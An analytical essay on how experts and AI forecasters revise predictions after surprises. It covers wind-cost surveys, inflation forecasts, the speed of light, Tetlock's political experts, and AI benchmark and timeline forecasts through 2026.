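The experts had correctly identified larger turbines as the most important cause of falling costs. They expected the typical onshore turbine in North America to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. By 2019 it had reached 2.5, 44% of the expected growth in 31% of the time. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the experts also underestimated how much auctions would push developers to cut prices.

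The survey told the panel to ignore interest rates and the price of materials such as steel. Both fell, which could explain part of the panel's error, but Wiser and colleagues estimate that allowing for this would narrow the gap for onshore wind by only about 5% of the cost.

Extending the trend would not have helped either. Onshore wind costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of the world's wind capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Offshore costs had been rising until 2014, so extending that trend would have wrongly predicted further increases. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* says that almost every forecast from that period was wrong.

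In 2020 the team surveyed 140 experts, who forecast 2050 costs 43% lower than the first panel had for onshore wind, 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and 45% lower for floating ones. The team's slides, *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (2021), show that the middle half of the new estimates barely overlaps with that of the old ones.

Most of that shift came from the new starting point. Both panels expected costs to fall by similar percentages from their level at the time. For onshore wind, the second panel's forecast implied a 13% fall for each doubling of capacity, the same as the old long-run rate. The experts had in effect treated the previous five years as a single drop, after which the usual pace would resume. An AI forecaster does the same when she resets her baseline to the latest benchmark record but keeps last year's rate of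 improvement.

The second panel did not widen its forecasts. Its low-cost and high-cost cases implied percentage changes similar to those in 2015, even though actual costs had just fallen below the first panel's low-cost case. The first panel's results gave some support for widening, because its more accurate members had expected lower costs and had also left a larger gap between their median and low-cost cases.

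Evidence is mixed on whether the second panel was more accurate. BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026) reports that the cost of offshore wind rose 12% worldwide in 2025, to $100 per megawatt-hour, and that recently financed British projects cost 69% more than five years earlier. The intergovernmental agency IRENA reports that the global average fell that year, to $78. The second panel had also been told to ignore interest rates and material prices. But if BloombergNEF is right, a panel that had extrapolated the rapid fall of 2014 to 2019 would have done much worse than the one that went back to the old rate.

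### Economists after disasters and the inflation surge

Natural disasters are a useful test because economists can't foresee them. Baker, McElroy and Sheng, in *Expectation Formation Following Large, Unexpected Shocks* (2020), matched individual economists' forecasts with disasters in 54 countries. Some economists revised their forecasts often and others only occasionally, which is one reason a consensus tends to underreact to news. After a disaster, those who usually revised only occasionally updated together, and the consensus responded to news faster. Those who revised often were already mostly up to date, and the disaster mainly made them more uncertain.

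A panel's median forecast can jump after a striking event because some members are reacting to the event and others are only then taking older news into account. Someone who attributes the whole jump after a famous AI result to that result will overestimate how much the experts learned from it.

The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 shows how hard it is to decide how much to revise a forecast after a surprise. In December 2020, the median policymaker at the US Federal Reserve projected inflation of 1.8% for 2021 and 1.9% for 2022. Inflation in 2021 was roughly 5.5%. By December 2021, the median projection for 2022 had risen by only 0.7 points, to 2.6%, and inflation in 2022 was again roughly 5.5%. By the middle of 2022, nearly all the policymakers rated their uncertainty about inflation as higher than usual, but they did not express that rating as a numerical range.

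Adding the last error to the next inflation forecast would have worked very well for 2022. The 2021 error of 3.7 points plus the 1.9% projection for 2022 gives 5.6%. The same rule would have failed a year later. Adding the 2022 error of 2.9 points to the existing 2.3% projection for 2023 gives 5.2%, but inflation that year was a little under 3%. The policymakers' revised projection of 3.1% was close. They also set interest rates, so their projections partly reflect what they planned to do about inflation.

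### Learning that moves away from the truth

Experts sometimes revise in the wrong direction. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) compared physicists' published error bars with more accurate values measured later and found that the error bars were too narrow.

The speed of light is their best-known example. In 1929, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements and recommended 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941, after a series of lower measurements, he recommended 299,776, again give or take 4. The true value is 299,792.5, so his first recommendation was off by 3.5 and his second by 16.5. Twelve years of extra evidence had made his estimate worse, but he gave the same margin of error.

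The measurements of the 1930s agreed, but they were less independent than they looked. A physicist will probably keep searching for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value and stop when it agrees. AI forecasters who look at one another's published timelines before answering could converge in the same way.

Better methods, some using radio waves, then raised the recommended value for the speed of light by 17 km/s, to 299,793.0 ± 0.3 km/s by 1955. Physicists also made the interval much narrower, which was justified even after a bad miss because the new instruments were far more precise. The new value was still off by almost twice its stated error.

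*Negative Learning* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster, 2008) gave a name to the problem of scientific beliefs moving away from the right answer over time. One of its cases was the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone would eventually disappear if the world kept releasing the chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators. Its estimate was about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s.

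The estimates covered the whole planet and the discovery concerned one region, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the models left out the chemical reactions on the surface of particles in polar clouds that cause the Antarctic ozone loss. New laboratory data improved the parts of the models that scientists already knew about, and the estimates became more reassuring. More data of the same kind would not have corrected the estimates, because the missing reactions were not among the possibilities scientists were comparing.

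### Political experts and their defences

A forecaster won't recalibrate after a miss if she persuades herself that it wasn't one. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes about two decades of research on 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. For some forecasts, Tetlock asked the experts to commit in advance to how much they would change their minds. Each expert estimated the probability that her own view of a situation was right, compared with the strongest rival view, and how likely each outcome would be under each view.

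Suppose an expert gives her own view an 80% chance of being right. She says that a certain government has a 20% chance of falling if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are. The government falls. By her own figures:

her view: 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

the rival view: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

Her confidence in her view should drop from 80% to 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%. If she says 75% instead, she has made 5 of the 23 points of revision she committed to.

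Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed lowered their confidence much less than their own earlier probability estimates implied they should. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded raised theirs by closer to the implied amount. The experts he called "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, resisted revision more than the "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas. Hedgehogs were also less accurate forecasters.

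Some experts also remembered their earlier forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. A forecaster who doesn't write down her probabilities can therefore lose the evidence that her forecast was wrong.

When Tetlock asked the experts to explain themselves, he kept hearing the same few defences. Some said that the conditions attached to their forecasts had not been met, or that an outside shock had upset a sound prediction. Some said that they had almost been right. Someone who had predicted the break-up of Canada, for example, could point out that Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. Others said that they were wrong only on timing and the event was still coming, or that they had made the right mistake, for example because overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it. Others said that politics was too unpredictable for one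 failure to count, or that something improbable had simply happened.

### When a defence is sound

Tetlock took these defences seriously. An expert's advance probabilities are quick guesses about complicated situations, and learning how an event came about can be a good reason to change them. A conditional forecast is not tested if its condition is never met. A close vote is some evidence of each side's strength. And if one kind of error does more harm than another, a forecaster may be right to lean towards the less harmful one, provided she said so beforehand.

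He also tried giving the experts credit for such arguments when he scored their forecasts. That narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but didn't close it.

The defences were suspicious because experts used them selectively. Those who had been wrong said they had almost been right, but those who had been right seldom said the outcome had been close. If close calls count, they should also make the experts who were right less confident. An AI forecaster can check herself by asking whether she would have accepted the same argument if it had counted against her.

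She can also work out how much a defence should affect her confidence. Suppose the expert learns that the government fell because of a freak scandal, and decides that the fall had a 30% chance under her view, not 20%. Her confidence should then drop to 0.24 / 0.36, or 67%, which is ten points higher than it would be without the defence but still 13 points lower than before the fall. To stay at 80%, she would have to claim that the fall was as likely under her view as under her rivals', which contradicts what she said before it happened.

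The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing is weaker for AI than for many political questions. A general claim, such as that a regime is unstable, can still be true after one wrong date. But most questions about AI ask when something will happen or what a score will be by a given day. A forecaster who expected a result in 2030 and saw it in 2026 was wrong about what she was asked to forecast. A forecaster who thinks an event is merely late should give a new date and a probability, so that this claim can be tested too.

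### What the studies found

| Experts | Surprise | Shift | Widening | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs (Boutros and colleagues) | Share returns outside their 80% intervals about 70% of the time | Little needed, because the average forecast was unbiased | From 12.3 to 14.3 points, when 40.6 was needed | Next interval held the return 29% of the time for those who widened, 19% for the rest |
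| Wind experts (Wiser and colleagues) | Costs fell past the low-cost case within five years | Forecast costs for 2050 fell by 43% to 54% | None in percentage terms | Unclear, with conflicting data on offshore costs |
| Economists (Baker and colleagues) | Natural disasters | Faster, mainly among the inattentive | Attentive forecasters became less certain | Consensus underreacted less |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | Inflation of about 5.5% in 2021 against a forecast of 1.8% | Next year's forecast rose by 0.7 points | Nearly all rated uncertainty as higher than usual by mid-2022 | Missed by about 3 points again, then came close |
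| Physicists (speed of light) | The 1941 value was 16.5 km/s too low | Up by 17 km/s | Narrowed from ±4 to ±0.3 | Off by 0.5 km/s |
| Ozone scientists | New laboratory data after 1979 | From 16.5% loss to between 2% and 4% | Not compared | Worse, because the models lacked a key process |
| Political experts (Tetlock) | Failed predictions | Much less than they had committed to | Not measured | Foxes, who moved more, were more accurate overall |

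These samples contain few independent events. The CFO study has thousands of forecasts, but they all concern one share index between 2001 and 2018, so they cover fewer than twenty separate yearly returns. In 2008, hundreds of CFOs were wrong about the same return. The wind surveys contain one surprise, and the Federal Reserve's record contains two consecutive surprises with related causes.

Selection is a problem in most of the studies. Only 5% to 8% of the finance officers invited to each survey replied, and only about half of those gave their names, which the researchers needed to follow them. The wind team dropped people who had retired or left the industry and invited many new ones, so some of the change between panels may reflect their different members. The second wind survey also required each expert to state a current cost, while the first supplied a default that most respondents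 accepted and that may have kept their forecasts too high.

The speed of light and ozone layer cases became famous because the estimates went wrong. They show that estimates can move away from the truth as people learn more, but not how often this happens.

None of these studies measured how much being wrong on one question changed the same person's forecast on another. The CFO study comes closest. It found that CFOs who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own projects, but it did not test whether being wrong about the market's return made a CFO widen the range for a project.

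## How forecasters revised after AI surprises, and how the revisions fared

Several AI forecasters published new forecasts after their earlier ones failed. Later results can show whether each revision was too small, too large or about right. Most of the revisions concern events years away, so only those about benchmark scores and time horizons have outcomes yet. The rest can be judged by two standards from research on general forecasting tournaments.

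### Small steps and good starting points

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 entrants, who could update their probabilities on each of 481 questions at any time until it closed. The average entrant made two forecasts per question and changed her probability by 20 percentage points when she updated.

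The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.5. Entrants who revised often and in small steps averaged 0.29, while those who revised rarely and in large steps averaged 0.43. The tournament's superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 percentage points at a time.

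People who revised in small steps were accurate mainly because they had started closer to the right answer and had less to correct, so shrinking one's revisions doesn't bring the same benefit. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each entrant's last forecasts as if every revision had been 30% smaller, the penalties rose by up to 4%. With revisions 20% to 30% larger, the average penalty fell by 0.3%, so the entrants had underreacted slightly. Frequent revisers started no better than others but improved as the question went on.

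A forecaster who has just missed badly started far from the right answer, so a small revision is probably not enough. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold where big shifts are common, as in drug trials, where data arrive in a few highly informative steps. Model releases look more like drug trials than like most of the tournament's questions. The advice to revise often probably applies better to AI forecasts, although revising even more often helped superforecasters much less, since they already revised often.

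### How much movement is too much

The second yardstick needs no outcomes, only a record of someone's changing probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the rule that evidence narrows uncertainty on average. They measure two things for an event with probability p:

movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all revisions

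uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose she forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads:

| Tosses | Her probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
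| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four series are equally likely, so movement averages 0.1875. Her uncertainty fell from 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875, to zero. If a forecaster's movement keeps exceeding the fall in her uncertainty, she is changing her mind more than what she learns justifies.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters from the IARPA tournament and found 20% too much movement. Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement, although their entrants' last forecasts had moved slightly too little. A forecaster can move too much along the way and still finish too close to where she started. Suppose she goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and up to 70% again, when the right final forecast was 80%. Her movement is 0.12 while her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04, yet her last forecast is 10 points too low.

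The test is of little use for judging a single AI forecaster. If she starts at 15%, her initial uncertainty is 0.1275, and a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of her squared revisions) above 20 times that, or 2.55. She would need 114 revisions of 15 points each to exceed this limit. She also can't fail the test by moving too little on one question, because a rational forecaster's estimates may happen to change very little.

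The test also needs the probability of a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of best guesses, such as expected dates, can never look irrational on its own, because the possible values could be spread over any range. So if a forecaster publishes only a year for human-level AI, nobody can check how she revises. Frequent questions with short deadlines would help, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away.

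### A second try at MATH and MMLU

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in two main rounds, centred on July and October. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. The Minerva model had reached 50% at the end of June, so their forecast left almost no room for two more years of progress. They had evidently not taken Minerva into account. Some may have run out of time to do so, and the subject experts, who forecast much higher scores, may have heard about the model sooner.

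By the final round the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the previous year's miss in Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again. But the new forecasts were still too low, as the Forecasting Research Institute later confirmed. In August 2023, with a year of extra evidence, the crowd on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The superforecasters' own forecasts implied about a 5% chance of each. The crowd gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the subject experts' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU.

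Steinhardt had made his own MATH forecast for 2024 at about the same time. His median was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A score of 97.5% means half as many errors as 95%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a score above 97.5%. He and the experts had revised their medians equally far, but he left a longer tail on the high side, where the last surprise came from. He attributed the difference to practice at calibration.

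The participants' views on long-run dangers changed much less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's mind. A published score can partly settle a question about scores, but no result available in 2022 could do that for a question about catastrophe by 2100.

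Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 have the best record of any early revision. He made them in July 2022, after progress that he said both he and the forecasters had underestimated. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus's crowd gave similar forecasts on the same date and did slightly better.

His reasoning was less accurate than his numbers. He had estimated how much each improvement he thought likely, such as larger models and better step-by-step prompting, would add to the MATH score. Most of those improvements happened. But he forgot that larger models would also train on more data, which raised the score, and that the next record-holder might train on less mathematical text than Minerva, which would lower it. GPT-4's developers fine-tuned it on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematics,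 against Minerva's 26 billion. His two omissions had opposite effects on the score, and two outcomes are too few to show how much of his success was luck.

The Hypermind forecasters also forecast again, with a month longer than Steinhardt had. Their MATH forecast was good this time, with a range that was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the outcome. Their MMLU forecast failed again. In July 2022 their median for June 2023 was 72.5%, about 14 points below the result, and when forecasts closed in August the result still lay far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had publicly called that median too low, because he estimated that combining two existing systems would already score 74.2%.

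Both of Hypermind's first-year forecasts were too low. Its forecasters corrected the one that had missed badly but did not apply the lesson to the other, although both were for language models' scores.

### Three answers to the 2022 miss

Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, was one of the forecasters who underestimated progress on both benchmarks. He finished 70th of 146 in the first year of the Hypermind contest. His *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) reports that he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. For transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, he raised his probability by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20% and moved his median from 2060 to about 2050.

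Lifland was unhappy with how he had arrived at these numbers. He had adjusted intuitively according to how surprised he was, without a clear idea of which abilities AI still lacked or what would show that it was gaining them. He thought very few people had a good enough model to do better.

A reader replied with two proposals. First, people should expect human-level AI sooner too, since the forecasts had all been wrong in the same direction. Second, forecasters should rely more on an outside view, meaning the usual pace of comparable cases, since detailed theories of AI progress kept failing. The reader suggested a median of about 35 years, based on a rough collection of how long technical grand challenges took to solve, and said forecasters should then shorten it because machine learning was moving fast.

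Lifland answered that people shouldn't rely heavily on a few results. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that the crowd expected more progress than happened. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question, but not enough to outweigh that finding.

Lifland was right to move his mathematics forecast earlier, but he moved it by 14 years when he needed to move it by 22, because AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Expecting earlier dates in every subject would have worsened forecasts that were already too optimistic, such as those for climate technology. The date of human-level AI is still unknown, though Lifland's later forecasts moved the way the reader proposed.

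He was right in principle to be cautious about small samples, but the evidence he set against the benchmark misses came from questions on other topics. Prieto later found that the crowd erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and on topics such as computing power, so an average over all the questions hides both errors. The two benchmark results were more informative about the crowd's benchmark forecasts than dozens of results on other topics.

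The reader's outside view gave a date of about 2057 before any shortening, later than Lifland's existing forecast of 2050. A narrower outside view would have served Lifland better. He wrote that he had given too little weight to how quickly AI usually beats new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, AI passed the human score in about a year and a half. Grand challenges and language benchmarks are both reasonable comparison classes, but only language benchmarks would have led him to expect such fast progress on MATH.

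Lifland also reviewed all his past Metaculus forecasts of numerical quantities and found that outcomes fell in the far tails too often. He suggested adding a very wide distribution, with a small weight, to every such forecast. This leaves the centre of the forecast where it is but keeps the probability of extreme results from being close to zero.

### A panel answers the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked members to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

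| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures are average expected levels among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters' second average was almost exactly the same as the experts' first, nine months earlier.

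Nobody can score these answers until 2040. A small revision may be right for such a distant question, and laboratory evidence suggests that people tend to overreact to news about distant outcomes. The direction of the revision fits the earlier record, in which superforecasters started with lower forecasts of AI progress than experts did and needed larger upward revisions.

The same survey included questions that can be settled sooner. Before the survey closed, a new model almost reached the METR 80% time horizon that experts had forecast for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

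The experts' two answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to the 3.4 hours they expected by December, but only about every three years to go from there to eight hours by mid-2030. At the seven-month pace, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. These are medians of separate questions, so no single expert may have held both views. But the wind-power experts made a similar choice when they accepted the new cost level and expected the old, slower rate of decline to resume.

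### One forecast retracted after a few weeks

On January 14, 2026, shortly before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon the organization would measure by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because more recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

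In February, METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

She had other reasons besides that number. Of the 19 METR tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. And she thought long projects might break down into shorter ones, so agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage work of almost any length.

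She raised her guess by much more than the measurement alone supported. On a steady path from five hours in November 2025 to 24 at the end of 2026, the forecast for February would have been about seven hours. The result was 12 hours, about 1.8 times that, and raising the December forecast by the same factor gives 42 hours. If the horizon instead doubled every four months from February, it would reach 68 hours by the end of December. To pass 100 hours by then, it would have to double about every 3.3 months.

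The measurement was also very noisy, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In July, Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that METR had run out of sufficiently hard tasks and that the best systems often completed work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours. On that evidence, her January range for December was still plausible, and systems were still some way short of 100 hours. She was right that February's result had made the low end of her range unlikely. She could have accounted for that by raising her median to about 50 or 60 hours and extending the upper tail past 100.

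Cotra revised some forecasts more than others after the surprise. In January she had put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2026, with no people needed to come up with ideas or carry them out. Other forecasters then told her this was a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she thought 10% was about right again. She argued that software engineering is only part of AI research and that the systems were still worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

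### Why a second surprise can count for more

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same months, a researcher at this AI safety organisation raised their probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten expectations, but the researcher updated only modestly on them, since some models are bound to be large jumps. The researcher made a bigger update when Opus 4.6, and probably the next Codex models, beat expectations that had already risen.

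An invented calculation shows why that order of weights makes sense. Suppose there are three possibilities: AI is still progressing at its old pace, it has made a one-off jump and will return to that pace, or it has moved to a lasting faster pace. The chance of a first surprisingly strong model is 10% under the old pace and 50% under either of the others. The chance of a second one, which has to beat the raised expectations, is 50% under the faster pace and 10% under the other two.

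| | Old pace | One-off jump | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After the first surprise | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| After the second surprise | 13% | 33% | 54% |

After the first surprise, most of the probability that the old pace loses goes to a one-off jump, and the odds of a faster pace only about double. The second surprise multiplies those odds by five, because a one-off jump doesn't explain it. If the two surprises share a cause, the second is weaker evidence. They may share one here, since Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came from one company ten weeks apart, though the Codex models came from another.

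The Redwood researcher also reported having underestimated AI agents on programming tasks that are easy to check, where an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. The researcher had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were around 20 times as long, and possibly over 100. The forecast for these tasks therefore rose to a horizon of years or decades by the end of 2026, at a 50% success rate.

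The forecast for AI research rose much less because the researcher also considered opposing evidence. AI systems still had poor judgement in many fields, and it was improving more slowly than their general ability to do tasks. Most AI research needs either expensive experiments to check a result or good judgement about what to try, so quick checking helps with only part of it. The researcher called these estimates unstable. The rise from 15% to 30% multiplied the odds by 2.4, and Lifland's 2022 rise from just over 10% to 20% multiplied them by about 2.2 at most. Both changes are small compared with the two forecasters' changes to their estimates for particular skills.

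### Dates that moved later, then sooner

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project lengthened its timelines during 2025, then shortened them in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

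AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes part of the change in dates to a new version of METR's test suite, which showed a faster trend, and to the forecasters' second look at existing data. It also cites three new models, including Opus 4.6, that then continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

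Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens his forecast by about six months at his new pace, or a third of his total revision. But he had already used Opus 4.6 as a data point and as a reason for the faster doubling time. Counting it a third time is fair only if it provided evidence beyond its score, such as how much useful work a model with a given horizon can do. Nobody has a record of past thresholds to check that judgement against.

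Later in 2026 the project added two more ways of dating the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He moved his forecast slightly earlier and became a little more confident. The agreement was a reason to narrow his forecast, but it was weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates because he had chosen the inputs to all three methods. His colleague Brendan Halstead widened his forecast instead. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for factors the model left out.

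Forecasters may have been updating carefully both when they lengthened their timelines and when they later shortened them, because the news from 2025 and the news from early 2026 supported opposite revisions. No automated coder had arrived by October 2026, so the forecast dates cannot be scored yet.

### Impressive news and surprising news

Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, explained in January 2026 why experts' timelines had grown longer. Opinion had swung back by the time the piece came out, and he called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In July he sorted the year's evidence by what he had expected in advance.

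Five developments had moved him towards earlier dates for AI that matches people at most work: useful AI agents had arrived about a year early, AI revenue had grown even faster than he expected, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, its Mythos model had jumped about three months ahead of trend, and running AI for longer on each problem had cost less than he thought. AI's weakness at messy practical work moved him the other way. In experiments, it had run a café and a shop, and both had lost money. He was unsure what to make of an original AI result in mathematics.

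Time horizons doubled every four months over the same period. Wiblin found this impressive, but he had expected it, so he did not revise his forecast. Forecasters who revise every time they read something impressive will count the same trend repeatedly.

One of the five items reversed a revision from January, when Wiblin argued that over half of the 2025 gains might have come from using more computing power per question, which would soon have made AI too expensive. He took back much of that argument after a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer. He noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

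Overall, his forecast moved about one year earlier. In January, fully automated AI research in 2027 would have shocked him, and he thought 2029 or 2030 was plausible. In July, 2026 would have shocked him, but he could imagine it happening in 2027 and thought 2028 was plausible.

Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, who wrote in March 2026 that events were around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines and that there were no longer strong numerical signs against transformative AI coming soon. If he meant that in 2021 he had given progress this fast about a 10% chance, the outcome was surprising but consistent with good calibration. A forecaster with a distribution that wide needs to shift probability towards its fast end but doesn't need a new model.

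### Correcting two specific errors

Todd separated the causes of his misses more clearly than the other forecasters did. One was forecasting halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the other was treating gains near the bottom of a benchmark's scale as small.

A forecast halfway between two trends will be wrong whichever one holds. Over a year, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The midpoint on a log scale is about 5.1-fold, which is off by a factor of 1.6 either way. It is still a reasonable best guess when both trends are equally likely, as long as the interval covers both. Cotra's January forecast gave too little room to the faster trend, since a four-month doubling time starting from five hours would have given nearly 48 hours by the end of 2026, above her 80th percentile.

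The second error matters most when scores are low. An improvement that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to about 18%, but a forecaster who adds two points expects 12%. Someone who measures progress in percentage points will therefore expect slow progress just before scores start rising quickly.

Todd's forecasts of August 2025, including the one for FrontierMath that AI beat by a wide margin, contain both errors. On LiveCodeBench Pro he expected AI to reach 23% by the end of 2026, and by his count it had reached 53% a year before that. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to be about three hours by the end of 2026. He forecast six, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October his forecast looked on track.

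Todd judged his own record, which consists of five formal forecasts, two of which missed. But he made both of those before the correction, which addressed the cause of the misses. He correctly continued to expect little effect on output and employment by late 2026, rather than simply making every forecast faster.

Todd suspects that only one of his forecasts is too high. He expected AI companies' revenue to reach an annualized $225 billion by the end of 2026. In July, Wiblin said that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion, so if Todd's forecast is too high, it is probably not by much.

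## Two mathematics surprises: the 2025 Olympiad and the 2026 Riemann proof

In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both results came years earlier than most forecasters expected. Well-informed forecasters learned little from the first, but people still disagree about how much the second should change forecasts.

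The less likely a forecaster thought a result was, the bigger her miss, but how far she should revise her other forecasts depends on the Bayes factor. To estimate it, she can ask whether the task was typical of the ones she forecasts, whether the cause of the success also applies to other tasks, and whether the result was already visible in the trend.

### What the Olympiad medals showed

Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, just enough for gold. In 2022, superforecasters had put the probability of an AI winning gold by 2025 at only 2.3%. Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals provided little evidence about new abilities because of bad luck in the choice of problems.

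Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. He gave the five 2025 problems that AI solved ratings of 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one 50. A normal year has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Since 2000, only one other year has had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

AI could already solve the easier kind of problem. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national Olympiad. When the testing group MathArena gave the new Olympiad problems to models already on sale, the best one solved the problem rated 25 and earned much of the credit on the two rated 15. In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability would have shown.

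Epoch AI also read the proofs. A person can solve most of the five problems by trying the obvious approach and keeping at it. On the easiest, a person can see that deleting one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it.

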